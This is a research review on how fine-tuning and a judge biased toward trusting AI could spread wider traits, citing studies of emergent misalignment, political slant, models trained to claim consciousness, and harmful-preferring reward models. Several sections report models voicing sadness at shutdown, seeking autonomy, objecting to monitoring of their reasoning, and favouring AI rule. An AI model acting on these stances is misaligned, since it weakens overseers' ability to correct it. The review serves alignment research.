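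In Therapy Talk, the protection came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues ran this control only in Therapy Talk, so it doesn't show what drove the larger models' behaviour in the other settings.

Most of the seven safety benchmarks tested did not predict which models would go wrong. Sycophancy scores did in Action Advice, where the less sycophantic models exploited users less (ρ = −0.87). In both advice settings, the judge also tended to give lower scores to answers that referred the user to a professional, although nobody had asked it to. A developer who trains on predicted user satisfaction could therefore discourage referrals to human experts without intending to favour AI.

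The study measured harm only in the setting where each model had trained. Its results provide a good deal of evidence about how the starting model affects what a judge can teach, but they don't show whether the training changes other traits.

### Why the starting model matters more in RL

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because RL can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. In SFT, the developer supplies the bad answer, however unlikely the model was to write it.

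Suppose a single number in the model controls the odds of a bad answer, whose current probability is p. The push that each method gives that number, on average, is

SFT on bad answers: 1 − p

RL with a score of 1 for bad answers and 0 for others: p × (1 − p)

The RL push is p times as strong, where p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer. If p is 30%, the difference is moderate. If p is one in a thousand, RL starts out a thousand times weaker. GRPO narrows the difference by dividing by the spread of the scores, but a group with no bad answers still provides no push. With eight answers per prompt, 94% of groups contain at least one bad answer when p is 30%, but only 0.8% do when p is one in a thousand. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't show this because it describes where training would end, not how long it would take.

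This would explain why safety training made a difference in OpenAI's RL runs. In the team's SFT experiments on GPT-4o, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions became about equally misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. The failed health run may be an extreme case, in which the safety-trained model gave too few wrong answers for the judge to reward.

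The same reasoning applies to character. If the ordinary assistant would give an answer once in 10,000 attempts and a malicious character would give it once in ten, training the model to copy that answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 1,000. An RL run would rarely include such an answer, because the model rarely writes it. A more typical rewarded answer might be a cheat that the assistant tries in 5% of attempts and the malicious character in 20%. Rewarding that cheat multiplies the odds by only four. The assistant can also learn to cheat more often, so a new character is even less necessary to explain the cheating. On this account, Yudelson and Ivanov's models could become habitual cheats but otherwise stay much the same.

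Eshuijs and colleagues found that a model's first answers were a poor guide to how it would turn out. In Therapy Talk, three sizes of the Qwen model started with no exploitation gap. The 4-billion-parameter version ended up worse than the two smallest models in its family, while the other two, both larger, stayed much safer. A sample of ordinary size can easily miss rare behaviour that would turn up in thousands of attempts.

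A fairer comparison of the two kinds of training would keep the behaviour the same and change only who writes the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes close, though it fine-tuned models on selected answers instead of using scores. The training prompts asked for the bad behaviour, which normally limits how far it spreads, and the test prompts included the same request. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on answers close to its own, and 21.6% after training on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave substantially fewer misaligned answers when trained on answers close to its own, but Qwen3-32B didn't.

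The limit on RL offers little protection against the stance that the trust-the-AI judge rewards. An ordinary assistant already sides with an AI in some of its answers, so the judge would have plenty to reward from the first batch. But because the model already does this sometimes, it could learn to do it more often without changing its character, so a broad shift is less likely than if it copied a zealot's answers. The outcome depends largely on what else those first pro-AI answers contain. The score applies to a whole answer, so if the answers that trust the AI also tend to belittle doctors or flatter the user, training will strengthen those habits too.

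## Whether a respectable stance spreads too, and how far

Most of the models described so far learned from examples of, or rewards for, plainly bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, giving wrong medical advice or cheating on tests. A judge with a subtle bias would instead reward answers a sensible person might give. If broad shifts happen only because bad answers imply a bad character, such a judge should be fairly harmless. But in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained models on defensible opinions, and the opinions spread widely.

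### Two hundred answers about economics

The main experiment used 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. A Claude model answered each question as a right-leaning economist, as a left-leaning economist and as a balanced textbook. On taxes, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxing capital distorts investment, and the left-leaning answer stresses that capital belongs mostly to the rich. Professional economists hold both positions. The instructions required dry academic prose and banned any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The researchers checked that every answer was defensible and stayed on topic, and all the data passed OpenAI's screening for fine-tuning.

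They then used SFT to train one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about other subjects, including criminal justice, medicine and personal relationships. GPT-4.1 also served as the rater, placing each answer on a scale from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For a prompt p and a dimension k, such as social values, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

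where s̄ₖ is the average rating over repeated answers. A negative shift is a move to the right. Averaging over the prompts on one subject gives that subject's shift, and breadth is the range of subjects whose shift differs significantly from zero.

Both slanted models shifted in the expected direction on all ten of the more ideological subjects. In the right-leaning model, the shifts ranged from −0.32 on criminal justice to −0.13 on cultural taste. On eight everyday subjects, such as food and shopping, each model shifted by about 0.13 on average. As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Their answers shifted by only −0.02 and +0.05, so the training hadn't shifted all answers equally. Ratings by three models from other families showed nearly the same pattern across subjects.

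Graham and colleagues also built datasets that a company might plausibly use. One pair contained practical business and finance advice. Another dataset contained workplace advice from a human resources (HR) consultant who tends to look for systemic causes when, for example, more women than men leave a firm.

| Training data | Examples | Mean shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
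| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| HR advice | 50 | +0.152 |

The HR advice had 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics with a quarter of the examples.

The researchers rated economics answers on the same scale, so dividing these figures by the shift on economics gives a rough spill ratio. On economics questions kept out of training, the right-leaning model moved by −0.26 and the left-leaning one by +0.24, which gives ratios of 0.72 and 0.70. Comparing the two models with each other removes any shift that comes from training on economics in general. They ended up 0.354 apart on other subjects and 0.50 apart on economics, a ratio of 0.71. Using only the ten ideological subjects raises the ratio to about 0.8.

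The ratio is this high partly because of what the scale measures. An answer counts as right-leaning if it stresses individual responsibility and as left-leaning if it gives systemic explanations. A model that had learned only one habit, explaining everything by incentives, would therefore look right-leaning on crime and education too.

The music experiment is harder to explain this way. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short questions about musical taste, with one set of answers preferring country music and another preferring pop, indie and hip-hop. Averaged over the same ten subjects, the country-music model moved by −0.22 and the other by +0.15. They also gave the models the Political Compass, a questionnaire written by people and scored without an AI rater. The original GPT-4.1 scored far to the left economically (−8.4) and strongly libertarian (−8.1), while the country-music model scored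 as right-leaning (+3.4) and authoritarian (+6.1).

The music answers contain some clues to the speaker's politics. One recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which is a moral judgement as well as a musical one. AI raters from six companies often rated the unlabelled answers neutral, but when they picked a side, they agreed with the researchers 91% of the time.

### How much training adds to a prompt

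A few examples in a prompt can also tilt a model's answers. To see how much further training goes, Graham and colleagues put five training examples into the original GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. Then

amplification over prompting = shift after fine-tuning − shift after prompting

They repeated the prompting with five different draws of examples. On economics itself, prompting had most of the effect that training had. The right-leaning examples produced −0.21 with prompting and −0.26 with training, and the left-leaning ones produced +0.17 and +0.24.

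On other subjects, training amplified the right-leaning stance much more than the left-leaning one. Left-leaning examples in the prompt moved answers on the ten ideological subjects by +0.15 on average, and training added only about 0.04 to that. Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved them by −0.01, while training moved them by −0.20, an amplification of −0.19. On criminal justice, the right-leaning prompt moved answers to the left by 0.11.

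Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview which way training will push a model. It worked well for the left-leaning data, but on criminal justice it would have misled anyone planning to train on the right-leaning data. They note that prompting and training differ most where training produces answers that safety training would normally suppress. A developer could run the same test by prompting a model with the answers a slanted judge rates highest. A shift in the model's views on other subjects would be a warning, but finding no shift would be only weak evidence that training would leave those views unchanged.

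The asymmetry is also hard to explain with the simple mixture of personas, in which the spill ratio doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. The right-leaning examples had a ratio of about 0.05 in a prompt and about 0.8 in training. A supporter of the persona view could answer that five examples are too few to override the Assistant's usual character on sensitive subjects. That is plausible, but it means the persona weights vary with the subject.

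### The balanced model moved too

The model trained on balanced economics moved slightly to the right on the ten ideological subjects (about −0.05). Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still leans right compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. The shift may also be a move towards neutrality, since GPT-4.1 began at about 0.58 on these subjects and becoming more even-handed would take it to the right. On everyday subjects, where it began close to 0.5, the balanced training hardly changed it.

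The balanced model also helps explain the most alarming results, which came from 85 prompts that invite extreme right-wing views, such as race science, and 85 that invite extreme left-wing views, such as support for political violence. A rater scored the answers from 0 to 1 for extremity. On the right-wing prompts, the original model scored 0.09, and the right-leaning and balanced models both scored 0.28. A repeat with more answers per prompt gave 0.14 for the original, 0.29 for the balanced model and 0.40 for the right-leaning one. In the repeat, then, more than half of the right-leaning model's increase also appeared in the balanced model, which had no right-leaning slant. The right-leaning model also scored 0.31 on the left-wing prompts, up from 0.11, although a free-market economist would be unlikely to hold extreme left-wing views.

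The academic style of the answers may explain some of this. Graham and colleagues noticed that the right-leaning model would entertain race science when a question sounded scholarly, but resisted conspiracy theories. When they rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot's tone but kept the arguments, the average shifts shrank to −0.13 and +0.16. A slanted judge would score answers in the policy's usual chat style, so these smaller figures may be the better guide to its effect. But when the model only had to pick one of two answers, the chat-style version of the right-leaning data had the larger effect, so the rater's scores may partly reflect tone.

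Tone alone can also do harm. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine and trained a model on them. They then tested it with users who described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user said a 5G tower was causing intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the user, while the retrained model sympathised. In this experiment, even answers to questions about hobbies moved by +0.27 on a scale from scientific to credulous, so the training seems to have changed how the model talks about almost everything.

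The effect was much weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. The right-leaning economics data moved it by −0.04, the left-leaning data by +0.09 and the HR data by +0.05. The balanced data moved it by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning data did. The right-leaning slant therefore had no visible effect of its own on this measure, although it did on the two-option test. Training more weights for longer increased the shifts, as researchers who stress the training recipe would expect. The study appears to rest on one training run per dataset, and its confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

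### Politics from sports teams

Graham and colleagues think a persona explains part of what they saw. A model trained on a snobbish professor's defence of classical music took conservative positions on transgender people and immigration but moved to the left on the environment. That mix of views looks more like a particular sort of person than a general move to the right. But they didn't examine the models' internal activity, and one of their results suggests a different mechanism. They asked the economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" 47% of the time, the right-leaning models 54–55% and the left-leaning ones 39–42%. Conservatives have no obvious reason to turn right at a fork, so this shift probably comes from the two meanings of "right".

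Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested a similar idea and got a much less clear-cut result. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to answer one question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned 99 teams from the American South and the other 98 teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and registered nine political questions in advance. The models answered each with a number from 0 to 9.

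Both trained models changed a good deal, but in much the same way. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage 9, while both trained models occasionally gave 1. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms and of abortion, so neither moved clearly to the left or the right. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical answers, they sometimes defended the answers, sometimes wrote nonsense and sometimes contradicted the answers, as when one explained a 1 for gay marriage by saying that the answer should have been 9.

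A southern or coastal persona can't explain this, because it should have made the two models differ. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions at all, since the original usually denies having any, or may have become less coherent. The format of the data may also have contributed. No real fan has 99 favourite teams, so the examples don't describe a person. They teach the model to spread its probability over about a hundred answers to one question, and doing the same on a scale from 0 to 9 would produce the scattered ratings Terry found.

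The music data were about as small and almost as remote from politics, yet they pushed GPT-4.1 in opposite directions. The answers in the music data expressed a consistent taste and often gave reasons for it, but the models and tests also differed, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. As in Kim and Choi's paired runs, the second model was important, because without it Terry might have concluded that a love of southern teams makes a model favour gun rights.

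### The same value on new topics

Two other studies used preference training and RL as well as SFT. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. The dilemmas cover six cultural values, including individualism, respect for hierarchy and tolerance of uncertainty. For each value, they trained one copy of a model towards each end of the scale. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RL with a learned reward model on Llama-3.1.

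The researchers kept two areas of life, work and family, out of training. The trained preference became about as dominant there as on new questions from the areas used in training. It also appeared when the models wrote free answers, although training had used only multiple choice. Models shifted towards the trained value with all three methods. For some of the reward models, the researchers made the training labels less one-sided by reversing 25% or 45% of them.

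This is strong evidence that a respectable preference spreads across topics, but it provides little evidence about whether other traits change, because Dierking and colleagues tested each model only on the value it had learned. For example, they never asked a model trained towards individualism the questions about hierarchy, though those questions were already available.

They did find one unintended side effect. As training went on, the models became worse at taking the opposite view when a prompt told them to. By the end of SFT, Llama-3.1 could hardly do this on multiple-choice questions, and it usually couldn't identify which of two answers expressed the opposite view. A little training on identifying the answers brought both abilities back to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. The loss came later in free writing, and some models could still argue for a view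 they no longer chose. If a slanted judge had the same effect, a policy might struggle to argue the dermatologist's side even when a user asked.

The RL in this study was simpler than most. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers calculated the average reward directly from the answers' probabilities instead of sampling. The policy therefore couldn't miss a reward by failing to try the right answer, as it can in open-ended RL.

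### Opinions on unseen questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared the methods more directly. They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, such as Democrats and Republicans, or people with more and less education. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on reworded versions of half the questions. In different runs, the share of examples that favoured the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%. They measured each model's preference as

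agreement = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the answers that match each group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and the distance from 0.5 gives the preference's strength.

Every model started with SFT. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. In the main comparison, the researchers introduced the imbalance only in the last stage, so when GRPO came last, the imbalance reached the model only through rewards. For each prompt, they rewarded answers that matched one group, and they set how often that was the first group. They used no KL penalty.

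On questions covered by the training, all five sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data, though the two that ended in GRPO did so least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO gets little signal once most of a model's attempts agree. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they matched the proportions in the data much more closely, but they still learned the preference.

The preferences also spread to questions that the training hadn't covered, at about half the strength. Averaged over the models, methods and mixtures, their strength was 0.35 on covered questions and 0.17 on uncovered ones. The ratio of uncovered to covered strength was about 0.6 for political party, 0.56 for religion and 0.31 for education. These ratios are probably a little high, because a model can lean one way on the uncovered questions for reasons unrelated to the training. The differences between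 them fit the persona view, since party presumably predicts a person's other opinions better than education does. But overlapping concepts could produce the same pattern if the overlaps reflect which opinions tend to occur together.

On the uncovered questions, most of the change occurred as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%. Outside that range, making the mixture more one-sided added little. If the pattern holds for judges, a judge with a subtle bias, favouring a stance in 70% of close decisions, could cause nearly as much spread as one that favours it every time.

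The training method clearly affects how strongly a model adopts a preference, but there is less evidence that it affects how far the preference spreads. Dierking and colleagues used different models for DPO and RL, and they warn that their measures of training pressure aren't comparable across methods. Liu and colleagues averaged over all five sequences, so we can't tell from those averages whether GRPO lowers the fraction that carries over or only the overall strength. Still, neither study suggests that spread to new questions happens only with SFT.

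Graham and colleagues tested whether a slant on one subject changes a model's views on quite different ones, which neither of the other two studies did. They used only SFT, on models that don't reason before they answer, and they list RL among the methods still to be tested.

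## Which characters a reward for deference to AI would favour

A preference seems to spread further when it reveals more about the person who holds it, as party opinions did in the survey experiment by Liu and colleagues. What trust in AI reveals depends on which characters hold it. No published experiment seems to have rewarded a model for deference to AI and then tested it on unrelated traits, and the nearest studies each cover only part of the question.

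### Three kinds of deference and who holds them

"Deference to AI" can mean at least three things. A model may advise users to trust an AI's answer over a person's, as in the example of the rash and the dermatologist. It may favour giving AI authority in public decisions, such as who gets parole. Or it may resist correction, for instance by arguing against being retrained or shut down. These views don't have to go together. A radiologist who relies on software to read scans may still want people to be able to switch it off.

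Human writing contains several characters who hold at least one of these views:

| Character | Advises trusting AI | Wants AI authority in public decisions | Resists its own correction | Other likely habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging assistant | If the user seems to want it | No firm view | No | Flatters users and avoids disagreement |
| Technocrat | If the AI has a better record | Yes | No, would replace a faulty system | Prefers statistics to public opinion |
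| Believer in AI superiority | Almost always | Yes | Probably, on behalf of all AIs | Belittles human judgement |
| Fictional AI that seeks control | If it gains influence | Yes, with itself in charge | Yes | Deceives and manipulates people |

The entries are guesses, based on how such characters usually appear in fiction and public debate. All four characters would sometimes give the advice that the judge rewards, so the reward doesn't single out any of them. Under the persona view, training could therefore lead to more flattery, a taste for statistics, contempt for people or a bid for power, depending on which character was most likely before training. Fewer characters would fit a reward for resisting correction.

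### Two deferential personas in competition

The earlier mixture example had one deferential persona, with a starting weight of 5%, that argued against shutdown in 60% of its answers about shutdown. Suppose instead that the 5% is split between a technocrat, with 4%, and a believer in AI superiority, with 1%. Both tell users to trust the AI in 90% of their answers. When the subject is shutdown, the believer argues against it 60% of the time and the technocrat 5% of the time, the same rate as the ordinary assistant.

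Because the two give the rewarded advice equally often, training multiplies their weights by the same factor. After the same three prompts as before, the technocrat has 63% of the weight and the believer 16%. Deference on new questions still rises from 14% to 73%, but opposition to shutdown rises only from about 6% to 14%. The spill ratio is 0.14, compared with about 0.7 in the original example. If the believer had started with 4% and the technocrat with 1%, opposition would have risen from 7% to 40%, for a ratio of 0.55. In general,

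spill ratio = believer's share of the deferential weight × (60 − 5)/(90 − 10)

The judge and the rewarded advice are the same in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that advice couldn't tell which persona had gained more.

The judge can separate the two personas if they defer in different situations. Suppose the technocrat sides with the AI in 80% of answers, making an exception when the human expert has a clearly better record, while the believer sides with the AI in 98%. Each prompt multiplies the believer's odds relative to the technocrat by about 1.19, and ten prompts by about 5.6. A judge that rewards trust in an AI even when the AI is plainly worse would therefore favour the believer, the more extreme character, while a judge that gives its bonus only in close cases would hardly distinguish between the two.

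There is little evidence about the characters' starting weights. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a rough clue from 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They examined 539 that their classifier had flagged because the user seemed to treat the AI as an authority. Users most often treated it as an expert, mentor or adviser, fairly often as an owner or master, and less often as a spiritual authority. If these roles are similarly common in pretraining text, the milder characters start with an advantage. But these figures describe how users treated Claude, and a model in training might favour a different character.

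### AI supremacy among misaligned answers

The insecure-code experiment provides some evidence that belief in AI superiority can go together with other bad traits. Besides the violent advice described earlier, Betley and colleagues collected an answer that called AIs inherently superior and said they should rule the world.

The broader effects of narrow training vary with the data and the model. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code showed no broad misalignment.

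Another limitation of this evidence is that it shows that training on bad behaviour can produce belief in AI supremacy, whereas the concern about the slanted judge is that rewarding trust in AI will produce bad behaviour. The second inference is weaker. Many evil machines in fiction think that machines should rule, but most people who trust a navigation app mean no harm. A judge that rewarded open calls for AI rule would probably favour a bad character, while one that rewarded advice to believe the AI would distinguish much less between good and bad characters.

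None of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues singled out in GPT-4o looks like a separate "AI ruler" persona. But their definition of misalignment excluded answers that expressed a desire for more power unless they were also malicious or illegal. Their test could therefore have missed a shift from answers that express trust in AI to answers that call for giving it more authority.

### Models that say they want to keep existing

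The closest experiment on resistance to correction is in *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious or having feelings. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on 600 short examples to make it claim both while still describing itself as an AI. They took no position on whether such claims are true. They tested the model on 20 preferences that were absent from the training data.

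The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also asked for more autonomy and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring, but it did so openly. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it sabotage a task. It also expressed more empathy towards people than it had before training. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions, but less.

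Resistance to correction fits more than one character. A hostile AI that seeks control, as in fiction, may object to being shut down, but so may an AI that thinks it has feelings and isn't hostile to people. In one of ten prompt settings, the trained GPT-4.1 talked about wanting unlimited autonomy, but it said this was so it could keep helping users.

A comparison with prompting gives the persona view some support. When Chua and colleagues told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after training, and much more strongly. A reader of the post on GreaterWrong suggested a different explanation. Many people believe that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, so a model that accepts it is conscious can infer that it has a claim to privacy, autonomy and survival. The preferences would then occur together because one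 supports another, whatever character the model plays.

The same could happen with deference. A model that learns that AIs judge better than people could conclude that AIs should make more decisions. It might then defer to AIs on public policy as well as personal advice, and perhaps on whether to shut AIs down, but this belief gives it no reason to start flattering users or lying to them. If it also started doing those things, a change of character would be the better explanation.

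Chua and colleagues trained by imitation, but Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used a judge in *When AI Says It Feels*, so their method is closer to the case of the slanted judge. They used GRPO to train five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 90 training questions, such as "Do you want to continue existing?", covered subjects including self-preservation, fear of death, independence and resistance to change. The judge was the same model before this training, and it scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested will, feelings or awareness.

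Like Kim and Choi, the researchers trained models in pairs. Each model rewarded for expressing feelings had a twin that started from the same weights and received the same rewards with the sign reversed. They trained five pairs from each of the five starting models. One question kept out of training asked whether the model felt anxious that its existence would end. One Qwen3-4B model said that it did, while its twin denied having consciousness, emotions or a sense of self.

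Scores on most unrelated tests differed by less than two percentage points within the pairs, though a few differences were consistent. The models rewarded for expressing feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower than their twins on TruthfulQA in all five pairs. They also scored 0.4 to 3.6 points lower on questions about social groups when the question didn't include enough information to answer it. They scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher on factual questions, most of which came with a user's opinion.

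One result suggests that a model can learn to describe itself as strong-willed without becoming harder to sway. The training questions included whether the model felt resistant when someone denied its opinion. Yet when a user doubted its answer, the Llama model rewarded for expressing feelings changed that answer 45% of the time, compared with 42% for its twin. The three Qwen models showed no clear difference.

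The experiment shows that a judge can bring out claims about an inner life with little effect on general performance, at least in small models. It provides much less evidence about character, because Ishikawa and colleagues didn't test for deception, opposition to oversight or deference to AI. Comparing twins also hides any change that both shared. The researchers generally used the first saved copy whose average score on the held-out questions exceeded 7.5, so longer training might have had larger effects.

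### The case for a change in advice alone

Critics of the persona view could argue that it overstates the effect of a small reward. Developers train assistants to be careful when they talk about AI. Ishikawa and colleagues note that rules proposed in 2022 barred an assistant from claiming preferences, feelings or opinions, and that post-training has generally followed that principle. If an assistant's caution about AI advice is a similar, specific habit, the judge's reward might weaken that habit and change nothing else.

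How cautious models are about trusting algorithms depends on how researchers ask. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models in mid-2024. They first asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease or driving a truck. All eight rated the human higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points depending on the model. When the researchers called the algorithm an "LLM agent", the models rated it even lower.

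The models then saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the true outcomes, and were asked which one to bet $100 on. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half the trials. The models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks. When the task was to predict whether an offender would commit another crime, they bet on the algorithm in 69.6% of trials, and Llama-3-8B did so every time. This is the closest available evidence on AI authority in public decisions, although betting on a forecaster isn't the same as saying it should decide who gets parole.

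On the six tasks used in both tests, six of the eight models expressed more trust in the human but tended to bet on the algorithm. This supports the critics by showing that a model's statements about AI can differ from its actions. A reward for pro-AI advice might therefore change the advice without affecting the model's other choices.

Much of the stated caution has since disappeared. Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in trust was close to zero, and all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their remaining tendency to favour the algorithm was not quite statistically significant.

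Other work suggests that current models already favour AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what sort of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to a matched AI-related one, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, although actual salaries in the matched pairs differed by only 2.7%. Recommending a career in AI is not the same as trusting an AI's judgement, but these results give little sign that the models are cautious about AI.

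These findings weaken the critics' premise more than their conclusion. If models already recommend AI fairly readily, training with the judge's rewards has less caution to remove. But the advice it rewards is also less unusual, so it is weaker evidence of a strange character. Supporters and critics of the persona view could then both expect a small shift from rewarding models for trusting AI advice. They would disagree more about rewarding models for resisting correction, because an ordinary assistant has less reason to do that.

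The rest of the judge's score may not counteract a small bonus for deference. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, for example by settling a moral question for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that took over. The researchers did not train a model on these scores, so the result shows only which answers the reward model favoured. If other reward models behave similarly, even a slight added preference for deference could be enough to make the judge favour answers that take over.

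Bo and colleagues' betting task could help show what such a preference had changed. If a human's record is clearly better than the algorithm's, a policy that had only lost its caution should still bet on the human, while one that had become a believer in AI superiority would be more likely to bet on the algorithm.

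## Whether a judge with one bias is already biased more broadly

The examples so far assume that the judge favours trust in AI but is otherwise fair. A real judge might have other biases. If developers trained the judge on a narrow set of preferences, that training could also have changed what it rewards on other subjects, much as training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's behaviour outside coding. A policy that picked up a range of new habits from such a judge might only have learned what the judge rewarded, rather than generalising from one narrow preference.

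### A thousand pairs of bad advice

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in reward models. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. Both were already good judges. Their developers had trained them on 26 million preference pairs, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found the series consistently stable in tests of several kinds of bias.

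Puri and Prakash gave each model 1,000 new pairs about either medicine or finance. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and the harmful answer was labelled as better. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor must see the child that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital. The users never stated a plan or belief, so the models couldn't learn to prefer the harmful answers just by learning to prefer agreement.

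The test used 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, careers and home safety, and 800 pairs of answers to Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions. A different AI model wrote the test pairs, so that the reward models couldn't rely on the style of the training pairs. Before the new training, neither reward model scored a harmful answer higher than the other answer in the pair in any of the eight fields, but they did in about 1% of the open-ended pairs. The table gives the rates after training and the spill ratios calculated from them.

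| Reward model and training | Harm preferred: trained field | Seven other fields | Open-ended questions | Spill ratio: other fields | Spill ratio: open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 99.0% | 86.0% | 16.9% | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Llama, financial | 100% | 97.3% | 36.9% | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, medical | 100% | 90.3% | 23.7% | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, financial | 100% | 95.1% | 51.0% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

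The preference for bad advice carried over almost completely to other kinds of advice, but much less to other kinds of questions. Results also varied greatly among the open-ended questions. After financial training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs about an annoying husband and in 18% of pairs about ruling the world. Before training, it scored the harmful answers about equally far below the sound ones on both questions, so the starting point doesn't explain the difference. A judge that had developed a general preference for harmful answers should have favored them on the question about ruling the world too. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that harm spreads most to prompts resembling the training data.

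A developer could easily miss the change. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both scores were still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's. Its score on the safety questions fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points respectively, but the Llama-based model still favoured the safe answer in most of them.

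The closest result to the trust-the-AI judge comes from a control in which Puri and Prakash trained another copy of the Llama-based model on 1,000 medical pairs. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the label favoured the politer one. This copy preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs and almost never on the open-ended questions. Training on a preference for politeness therefore made the judge much less broadly biased than training on a harmful preference did. The 9.5% may be partly due to flaws in the data, because the polite answers were also longer, vaguer and more hedged, and the harmful answers in the test tended to be more reassuring and more hedged. When Puri and Prakash trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the figure rose to 19.4%.

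### How the scores flipped

A reward model computes its score from its internal activity at the last token of an answer:

score = |w| × |h| × cos α

Here h is the activity, w is a fixed direction that the model uses for scoring, and α is the angle between them. An angle below 90 degrees gives a positive score. In the Llama-based model, |w| × |h| stayed at about 144 throughout, so only the angles mattered. These are the angles for the average sound and harmful answers, with the scores they imply:

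| Llama-based model | Angle, sound | Angle, harmful | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| After politeness training | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| After medical training | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The model's activity for sound and harmful answers first became far more alike, which Puri and Prakash call compression. Politeness training caused as much compression as harmful training did, so they attribute it to the narrow fine-tuning itself. The activity for harmful answers then rotated past that for sound answers towards the scoring direction, w, which left the harmful answers about one degree closer to it. This rotation occurred only with harmful data.

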